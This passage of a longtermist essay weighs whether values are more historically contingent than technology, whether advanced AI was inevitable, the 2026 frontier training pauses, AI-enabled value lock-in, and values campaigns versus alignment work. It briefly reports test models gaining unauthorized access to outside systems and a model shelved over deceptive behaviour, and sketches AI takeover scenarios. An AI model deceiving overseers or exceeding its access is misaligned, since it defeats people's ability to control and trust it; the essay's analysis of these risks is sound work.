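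The lists of multiple discoveries cannot rule this out. Most of the people on them lived in Europe or North America during the last few centuries, so they already shared the culture whose contingency is in question. The telephone's five inventors show that a society full of inventors was likely to produce it, but not that such a society was likely to arise.

A defender of the asymmetry claim can argue that another society would eventually have developed a culture of inquiry, even if it took thousands of years. The contingency of industrial technology would then lie mostly in its timing. But the same argument applies to antislavery, and we have only one case of each to judge by. If the critics are right, industrial technology depended more on wages and coal than on a culture of inquiry. British coal would be in the same place in any rerun of human history, although British wages might differ.

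### Competition as a common filter

Technologies and values may also be linked because the same rivalries affect both, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies differ in their tools, institutions and beliefs, and some combinations make a society richer or better at war. Those societies expand, while their rivals copy them, submit to them or disappear. Eventually, the survivors resemble one another in whatever affects wealth and power, even if few people wanted that result. Dafoe thinks people can still have a large influence on technology in a particular time and place, and that competition constrains them mainly at larger scales.

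Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* offers a Marxist version, in which better technology makes a state or culture more likely to survive conflict with others.

Competition selects for institutions as well as machines. When Japan rearmed in the nineteenth century, its government also introduced conscription and compulsory schooling and ended the samurai's hereditary privileges. A modern army needed recruits from every class and officers who could read manuals.

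The strength of the filter depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose 1 per cent of societies have a practice, and in each generation the odds of finding it in a society rise by half because those societies expand or others copy them. Half of all societies will have the practice after about 11 generations, or under 300 years. If the odds rise by only 1 per cent per generation, reaching half will take more than 11,000 years, about as long as people have farmed.

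Competition therefore leaves many outcomes open. It has little effect where rivalry is weak, as it was for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders adopt foreign technology faster when they fear attack or coercion, and that the strength of this pressure depends on how power is divided among states. Competition is also bad at eliminating practices whose harm takes generations to appear, such as irrigation that slowly makes farmland salty. It has little effect on values that put their holders at no disadvantage, such as a belief about which day of the week is holy.

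Values of this last kind can still spread with a powerful society, as the necktie and the seven-day week spread with European empires. Competition may have made it likely that some industrial power would dominate, but that power could have had different styles of dress.

### Comparing useful and neutral traits

Dafoe's argument suggests a rival to the asymmetry claim. Perhaps what makes an outcome likely to recur is how much it helps a society compete, and it makes no difference whether the outcome is a technology or a value. Examples from history can be sorted accordingly:

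| | Helps a society compete | Makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Writing, copper smelting, firearms | Keyboard layouts, stringed instruments |
| Value or institution | Taxation, care for children, schooling for girls | Not eating pork, vegetarianism |

Most of the examples fit the rival hypothesis. Writing, copper smelting and taxation all appeared in both hemispheres. Before 1492, people in the Americas had drums and flutes but few if any stringed instruments, although many hunted with bows and knew the sound of a plucked string. Vegetarianism had a similarly limited range. The Pythagoreans of ancient Greece avoided meat, but the practice became common only in India.

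Firearms fit less well because they seem to have been invented only once, in China, and then spread across Afro-Eurasia. Competition can explain why nearly every state adopted guns, but not why anyone made the first one. A useful technology or value may therefore be contingent in its origin but very hard to stop once it appears.

Even if the rival hypothesis is true, technologies could be less contingent than values on average. Suppose useful outcomes appear in 90 per cent of reruns of history and neutral ones in 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of technologies but only 30 per cent of values are useful, the average technology appears in 76 per cent of reruns and the average value in 41 per cent. The weak form of the asymmetry claim would then be true, but it would predict individual cases poorly. Someone choosing a cause would do better to ask whether competition favours the outcome than whether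 the outcome is a value.

The hypothesis that competition spreads useful technologies and values becomes true by definition if anything that spread counts as useful. A fair test would first have people rate the usefulness of each outcome without knowing how often it had recurred. If technologies still recurred more often than values that were just as useful and described just as broadly, competition could not explain the difference, and this would support the claim that values are more historically contingent than technology.

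Abolition, for example, would be hard to rate. Suppressing the slave trade cost Britain a good deal, but Britain remained the leading naval and industrial power throughout the campaign, so the competitive disadvantage can't have been very large. Free workers may also suit an industrial economy better than slaves. If these effects roughly cancelled out, the rival hypothesis implies, as MacAskill believes, that abolition could have gone either way. If free labour gave a country a clear advantage, the hypothesis implies that abolition was much more likely than he thinks.

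### Whether selection has become too weak

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition used to keep values in check but no longer does. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that for most of history the world had many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful customs. Modern cultures are fewer and larger, and wealth and peace let them survive harmful customs. Their norms also change faster now. Hanson concludes that shared values are drifting, and that some of them will eventually harm the societies that hold them. He thinks technologies and business methods are in much less danger, because firms that choose badly still go bankrupt.

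The loss of variety matters because when cultures are separate, some may avoid the mistakes that others make. If ten independent cultures each have a 10 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous norm, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten if they merge into a single culture.

Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. By 2023, South Korea's had dropped to 0.72 children per woman, far below the 2.1 or so needed to keep the population steady. At that rate, each generation is roughly a third the size of the one before. He thinks groups with many children and strong barriers against outside influence, such as the Amish, could eventually replace today's dominant culture.

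One reply is that the world is less uniform than Hanson suggests. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values had moved further apart since 1981, though birth rates have still fallen in most countries. People can also notice a problem and change course before it destroys their society, although governments that have tried to raise birth rates have had little success so far. The values that selection favoured in the past were not necessarily good, either. Early farming states that competed for survival kept slaves and sacrificed captives, so a period of weak selection may have helped reformers end practices that competition would have tolerated.

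This last reply doesn't answer Hanson's prediction, because a humane culture can still disappear if it has too few children or persuades too few newcomers. If he is right, values are more contingent now than they were when selection was stronger, but only the ones compatible with long-term survival will last.

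## Whether the arrival of advanced AI is itself inevitable

People who think somebody was bound to build advanced AI usually cite rivalry between companies and countries. Advanced AI here means software that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). That November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei knows the industry well, but he has an interest in this conclusion, because building a dangerous technology is easier to justify if someone else would build it anyway.

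Even if he is right about the capability, the date, the design and the use of advanced AI could still have been different.

### If one developer vanished

The gap between a leading developer and its nearest rival roughly measures how much longer the world would have waited without the leader. Google and Anthropic took about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The gaps have since narrowed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

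The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Many of the best Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download them, so this is also roughly how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, so ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months longer.

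The field would therefore probably have lost only months if any one company had closed in 2026. But a follower that copies the leader has not made the discovery independently. Chinese developers can read American research, buy training materials more cheaply once they are no longer new, and use distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million.

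The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much this copying helps Chinese developers. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Future data could test the institute's estimate, because Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the safeguards last and the gap stays at seven months, Chinese developers were more independent than the institute believes.

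A delay of 14 months gives a Con of only about 0.001 over 1,000 years. But without any American developers the delay could be much longer, since Chinese developers might need more time to cover the same ground with a sixteenth of the computing power. They also built on American work. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models, in 2017, and OpenAI's ChatGPT showed in 2022 that there was a mass market for the technology. As with the first Soviet atomic bomb, the lag of a country that learned from the leader is weak evidence of how long independent invention would have taken.

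Older multiple discoveries are better evidence. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, several people independently worked out backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, although few researchers were then interested in such networks. This suggests that if history were rerun from 1970, people would probably develop trainable neural networks again, given cheap enough computers, but it does not show that anyone would spend billions of dollars making them larger.

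### Chips and money

The timing of advanced AI depended heavily on computing power, and a few companies control its supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML and its partners needed decades to make the method work, and ASML's Japanese rivals gave up.

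If ASML had failed too, progress would have been slower, but language models would still have appeared. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100 chips, which TSMC made with an older kind of light. The field also had some luck. Nvidia could afford to develop powerful graphics chips because people bought them to play video games. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train the neural network that led many others to take up the method. Without a large market for games, suitable chips might have come years later.

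The Institute for Progress's estimate can be used to gauge the effect of a chip shortage. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount, a developer that loses half its computing power falls back by only about three months. But this applies to one developer while others keep advancing. If chips had stopped improving for everyone, the delay would have grown every year.

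Investors could also have slowed the field. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. It also reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, with only 27 per cent going to serve paying customers and the rest to training, research, free users and other uses. AI companies can spend like this only while lenders and shareholders expect large profits later, and lenders have already become warier of weaker borrowers. A financial crash in 2023 might have delayed today's models by several years. But it would not have erased the published research or the chip factories, so a loss of confidence alone probably could not have prevented advanced AI for good.

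### Whether language models were the only route

Today's leading systems are large language models, neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train them further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

People who think any civilisation would have taken this route often appeal to the scaling hypothesis, which Amodei discusses in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The hypothesis is that neural networks improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, and that the details of the method matter much less. If this is true, developers should use the largest and most varied supply of data they can find. Once billions of people had used the internet for decades, that supply was text, which covers most of what people know and costs little to collect.

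Other researchers think the field could have gone another way, and some think it should have. In 2017 DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. At the time, many researchers expected general AI to come from programs that learned by acting in games and simulated worlds. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed another design, in which a machine learns how the world changes by observing it and uses that knowledge to plan. The transformer suits graphics chips very well, and Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit existing chips and software.

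No other approach has yet produced a system as general as a large language model, which is some evidence for the scaling hypothesis. But the others have received far less money, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between light-water reactors and their rivals. Some kind of large neural network trained on a great deal of data seems likely in most histories with cheap computing. It is much less certain that text would come first, or that the transformer would be the standard design. Whether text comes first could matter far more than a keyboard layout does, because a system that learns from human writing picks up human concepts and moral language from the start, while one that learns only by playing against itself does not.

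### The slowdowns of 2026

Until 2026 no leading developer had shown that it would hold back its best models to its own serious disadvantage. That changed after test versions of several companies' models gained access to outside computer systems without permission. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a report that the model had not met safety standards.

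Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its data, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

| Decision in 2026 | What followed | What had changed by early December |
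|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training in August | OpenAI was training again by September | The date |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access for the models | The date and the working conditions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | The version released, and the date by about seven weeks |
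| Anthropic delays pretraining from November | Pretraining is due to start in January at the earliest | The date so far |

Only the shelved release changed an outcome, and a very narrow one. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, but Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes its replacement as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI also claimed that the replacement beat Anthropic's strongest model on a test of such work, which suggests that the lead can still change hands soon after a company has held back. Anthropic's pause is only partial, since its smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said, however, that he would extend the delay if security progress did not satisfy him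 by January.

The companies were also asking for a longer slowdown. By August its slogan was "pacing the frontier", and an open letter had the same name. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the developers had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

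His second essay turned these ideas into principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Over eight generations of models, 90-day waits would delay progress by about two years if all other progress stopped during them, which it would not. He would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he did not specify the thresholds.

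OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing, and the company's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other companies held themselves to similar standards. A company in this position may be willing to slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same, much as a gentleman who privately disliked duelling might have refused a challenge only if he expected others to refuse too.

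A government could remove that problem by setting one rule for everyone, but the American government refused. President Trump dismissed the idea two days after the companies' leaders raised it (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China that he wants the United States to win with minimal regulation. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he still opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). The next day he said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics (L.A. Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026).

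### Whether China would build it anyway

Trump makes the same argument from competition that defenders of inevitability make about steam power and guns. Its weak point is the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects that the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it. Copying therefore weakens the case for inevitability, because it makes followers look more independent than they are and gives the leaders more influence over the pace of the whole field than a seven-month gap would suggest.

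The leaders can use that influence in either direction. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up everyone else, though he thinks it can also raise safety standards by example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race, and that its standards are still far too low to justify this.

A lasting refusal to build advanced AI is possible in principle. So few companies can make advanced chips and the machines that print them that a handful of governments could stop most frontier training if they agreed to, which would be easier than banning a technology that anyone can build in a workshop. But they would have to keep up the ban as chips and methods improved, and advanced AI offers far more wealth and military power than human cloning does. Nothing that companies or governments did in 2026 came close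 to such a ban. The pauses show that people can delay advanced AI by weeks, and perhaps by years if governments join in, but they are very little evidence about whether it will ever arrive.

As with the atomic bomb, though, even a short delay could have lasting effects if it changes whether people keep control of the technology. Nobody yet knows whether the time gained in 2026 has made people more likely to keep control. It is also unclear whether American law will change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party has not settled its AI policy and that some of its incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own powers.

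## Choosing between work on values and technical work on AI

Even if somebody would build advanced AI anyway, people who care about the distant future still have to decide what to try to change about it. Some do technical work, such as making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others try to change what people want, for instance by persuading them to care more about animals. The asymmetry claim seems to favour the second group. If other researchers would soon have found the same safety method, finding it first only makes it available sooner, while a campaign for a neglected value might change the outcome.

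In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) apply this reasoning to the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a community takes into account. They hold that technological progress tends to be inevitable unless a catastrophe such as nuclear war intervenes, while social progress rises and falls. Someone who changes the direction of moral change could therefore do much more good than someone who only speeds it up. They fear that people will create huge numbers of sentient computer programs and treat them as farm animals are treated now. Anthis and Paez consider technical research on AI another promising way to prevent this, but would put widening the moral circle first.

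They infer that technological progress is inevitable from the fact that it rarely reverses, but an invention can be hard to lose even if it was never bound to be made. They also think society is unlikely to exclude women or children from the moral circle again, so they worry mainly that the circle will stop growing too soon. The treatment of animals gives them some reason to worry. About 87 per cent of American adults believe that farm animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet about 99 per cent of the country's farm animals live on factory farms. The share of Americans who called themselves vegetarian stayed at around 5 or 6 per cent between 1999 and 2018.

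MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make a broader case in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. They separate the chance that civilisation survives from how good the future will be if it does. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. If the higher figure is right and civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the value of the futures in which civilisation survives would raise it to 16 per cent. The value of those futures has more room for improvement than the chance of survival, but it may also be much harder to change.

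### How AI could make values last

Campaigners have often changed a society's values, only for later generations to change them again. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could end this pattern. MacAskill quotes their definition of lock-in in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025): a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before, and none is likely to adopt values from outside it.

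On this definition, a locked-in world can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might be very different a thousand years later. But the range of likely futures could still depend on which country had won.

MacAskill summarises how a dominant country, company or alliance could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the system the power to do so, perhaps by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. Copies stored in several places would protect the system from accidents. Whenever newer versions had learned enough that their goals might have drifted, the original could be restarted to check them, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

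Other causes of change might disappear too. Rulers have always died, and their successors have often disagreed with them, but AI might help rulers live indefinitely or let them design successors who share their values. A single dominant world power would have no foreign rivals to overthrow it, and if every important discovery had already been made, no new inventions would disrupt society.

A government would not need all of these powers at the start. MacAskill imagines one that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Ten periods, each twice as long as the last, would total 10,230 years. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If the risk halved after each period, that chance would be 81 per cent. The argument therefore depends on the risk falling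 quickly as technology improves.

These steps show that lasting control may be possible, but people would also have to want it. MacAskill thinks some will, because rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But such efforts have often failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

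### Deadlines and the chance of success

Even if values are highly contingent and AI could make them last, work on values does not necessarily do more good than technical work. The SPC framework multiplies significance, persistence and contingency to estimate how much value an event adds if it happens. Someone choosing a career also needs to consider tractability, which is how much their work would raise the chance of that event. Suppose a successful values campaign would have a contingency of 0.5 and a new safety method 0.02, and that they are equal in significance and persistence. If a year's work raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million and the method's by one in a thousand, the technical work adds 40 times as much expected value.

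Safety research may also be more contingent than other research because it has a deadline. If a method would prevent a disaster in 2040 but researchers don't find it until 2045, the five-year delay decides whether the disaster happens. A deadline can therefore turn timing contingency into outcome contingency, which does not fade as the horizon gets longer.

Suppose that people keep control of AI permanently if a safety method is ready in time, and lose it permanently if not. If research raises the chance that the method is ready from 0.5 to 0.6, a sixth of the expected duration of human control is due to the research, so its Con is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If a campaign raises a value's chance of prevailing permanently from 0.30 to 0.31, its Con is 0.01/0.31, or about 0.03. The technical work is then the more contingent of the two, contrary to what the asymmetry claim would lead us to expect.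 But these numbers are invented, and others reverse the order:

| Chance that the method is ready | Con of the research | Chance that the value prevails | Con of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.17 | From 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.03 |
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.17 | From 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.17 |
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.17 | From 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.25 |
| From 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.02 | From 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.03 |
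| From 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.01 | From 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.50 |

In the last row, both projects add one percentage point, but the campaign's Con is about 45 times as high. If human control and the value are separate goods of equal worth, the projects do equal good, because the value's much shorter expected duration offsets the campaign's higher Con. Suppose instead that the future goes well only if people keep control and the value prevails. If the two are independent, the chance of both starts at 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The research raises it to 0.0091 and the campaign raises it to 0.018, so the campaign adds 90 times as much. When a good future requires both, the project with the higher Con always adds more.

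Work on values can have a deadline too. Anthis and Paez point out that speeding up a moral change could alter the long-run outcome if it affects which values people hold at lock-in. A slowdown, such as the companies' pauses in 2026, would give both kinds of work more time if it lasted.

How much difference either project makes depends partly on who else is working on the problem. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make AI follow instructions, since few customers would pay for a system that didn't. Many researchers therefore work on this, and if one gave up, another would probably find the same method soon. Companies have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, so research on that kind of safety is probably more contingent, even though it is just as technical.

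### Whether campaigns cancel out or fade

In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be a particularly desirable goal even if it were possible. One of his objections is that competing campaigns can be zero-sum, with one side gaining only what another loses. If one group persuades a thousand people to adopt a value and its opponents persuade them to drop it, both have wasted money they could have spent on a shared goal, such as preventing human extinction. He also thought that a campaign's effect may not last, because people's values may change as they reflect.

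Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, replies that values are seldom exact opposites. People who care little about animals usually lose little when others start to care, and good arguments help people work out what they believe, whichever side gains. He also notes that in ordinary politics, each group promotes its own priorities and the groups later compromise in parliament. His reply works well for ideas that most people have never considered, but less well when acting on a value would require people to give something up. Farmers and meat eaters, for instance, would have good reason to fight a ban on factory farming, and the two sides could then use a lot of resources cancelling out each other's efforts.

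Neglected values may be the easiest to spread. Baumann thinks the philosopher Peter Singer had so much influence on the treatment of animals partly because he was a pioneer. A value with 5,000 supporters needs 50 more to grow by 1 per cent, while one with 50 million needs 500,000. But a value can be rare because few people find it attractive, and then the first few supporters may be the only easy ones to win.

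If values are highly contingent, a value that one small group can establish may be just as easy for another to remove. Suppose a society that holds a certain value has a 1 per cent chance each year of dropping it, and a society without it has a 1 per cent chance each year of adopting it. A campaign that establishes the value today makes society more likely to hold it later, but this effect shrinks by 2 per cent a year. After 20 years 67 per cent of the effect remains, after 100 years 13 per cent, and after 500 years almost none. High contingency therefore helps a longtermist only if something soon stops values from changing. In 2025 MacAskill cited a forecast of a 77 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2045. If values were locked in soon after human-level AI arrived, much of a present campaign's effect could last until lock-in.

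A campaign could also matter without permanently changing society's values. Baumann argues that it may recruit people who go on to influence how others build AI. In that case, it only needs to affect those people for a few decades.

Campaigners may be mistaken about what is good. If someone thinks their moral view has a 70 per cent chance of making the future better and a 30 per cent chance of making it equally worse, they should expect only 40 per cent of the benefit they would expect if they were certain. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* points out that efforts to widen moral concern can also backfire and do harm overall. Anthis and Paez reply that societies have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them. That seems right, but we are judging the past by modern values, which would look better to us than older ones even if they had arisen by accident.

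### Whether people would agree after reflection

Early values would matter much less if people with enough time and good advice ended up agreeing. Technical researchers could then concentrate on keeping AI under control and leave moral questions until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would work. They think people now agree about things such as health and wealth mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of them, people would pursue their final aims more directly, and small differences between those aims could lead to very different outcomes. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy a person's preferences.

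Better advice might not close the gap. People could choose AI advisers that shared their starting assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers, or ignore advice that seemed alien to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that agreement on the right values is unlikely whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If they don't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have nothing to converge on. Similar human instincts might still lead people to similar views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think these instincts are far too vague to settle which of countless possible kinds of experience are best.

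Their argument suggests that the far future's values are contingent, but it doesn't show that anyone can steer them. If small differences in direction lead people so far apart, a campaigner can't predict where today's persuasion will eventually take them. In his Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill says an effect must be both persistent and predictable to answer the objection that our influence washes out. A campaign whose long-run results are effectively random would fail this test, however contingent those results were.

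MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in bargaining. They imagine a majority that wants a familiar kind of utopia and a minority that wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, each could get nearly everything it wanted. Under the right conditions, a good outcome might therefore need only a small minority with the right values. Helping many groups keep some power could then matter more than winning a majority for any one view.

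### Work that is both moral and technical

People can use AI to preserve a set of values only if the AI reliably pursues them. Some people therefore think alignment has to come before work on values, because even if a campaign persuaded every voter, an AI system with other goals could still determine the future. This is a good reason to want alignment solved, but the same methods would let a dictator preserve his own values indefinitely, so whose values the AI serves matters more as alignment improves.

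Opposition to an AI takeover also depends partly on a judgement about values. MacAskill argues that an AI that took power would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be worse in the long run must believe that the AI's values would be worse than ours, so they can't consistently claim that nobody can tell which values would make the distant future better.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill distinguishes three approaches to AI safety: value-alignment, which makes an AI want to do good; corrigibility, which makes it willing to accept correction from people; and control, which stops it from doing harm even if it tries. He supports all three, but thinks concern for the quality of the future makes value-alignment more important. Governments may depend heavily on AI advisers, and an adviser of good character could challenge a selfish plan.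 If AI did take over, one that cared somewhat about people might at least leave them the Earth and let them govern themselves.

Value alignment requires somebody to decide what an AI should value. Leading developers now write down the principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. During the present stage of AI development, it generally prioritizes not undermining human oversight over Claude's other ethical aims. It also encourages Claude to treat moral questions as open instead of applying one fixed theory. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, focuses more on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, and then those of users.

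MacAskill predicted in 2025 that companies would probably not produce AI that was uncertain about morality and wanted to find out what was good. He expected them to prefer reliable, uncontroversial judgements. Anthropic's constitution is some evidence against this, though training a model on a document does not guarantee that the model acquires the motives described there. The constitution gives priority to oversight because an AI that is confident it knows what is right may have a reason to resist correction, a conflict that MacAskill also recognises.

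The principles that AI companies write for their models are probably highly contingent, because a few people write them and could easily have chosen different ones. A good argument might change the wording within months, whereas changing the values of a whole country can take generations. But a company can rewrite its principles for the next model, so their persistence is low unless early models influence their successors or advise governments at a critical time. Technical work matters just as much, because a written principle achieves nothing unless the model follows it in situations that its developers did not foresee.

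People who doubt their own moral views can work on how an AI revises its values. MacAskill thinks a slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning could correct itself, while an AI with slightly mistaken values would be more likely to preserve them. He also suggests that new laws about AI should expire unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, started under temporary agreements, and its members began negotiating permanent ones five years later. Expiry dates would make it harder to entrench a mistake by accident, though they would not stop a government that could ignore them.

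### Which beliefs favour which work

The choice depends on several beliefs that people can hold in different combinations:

| Belief | Work it favours |
|---|---|
| Safety methods may not be ready when advanced AI arrives | Technical work |
| Companies will make AI safe anyway, for commercial reasons | Work on values |
| AI will soon lock in the values of whoever controls it | Work on the values of developers and governments |
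| Values will remain easy to change for centuries | Technical work, because campaigns will fade |
| Reflection would lead most people to the same good values | Technical work, and giving people time to reflect |
| Reflection would leave people divided | Work on values, or on sharing power and bargaining |
| One's own moral views could easily be wrong | Technical work, or temporary laws |

Baumann tentatively thinks that influencing technology directly could do more good in the best case than influencing values, but that good opportunities to do so are harder to find. He suggests combining the two by influencing the values of the people who build the technology.

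A person's abilities can matter more to this choice than any of these beliefs. In the first row of the table of Con figures, the research is about five times as contingent as the campaign. If a good future requires both, someone who could raise the value's chance of prevailing by six percentage points, rather than by one, would do as much good by campaigning as by research.
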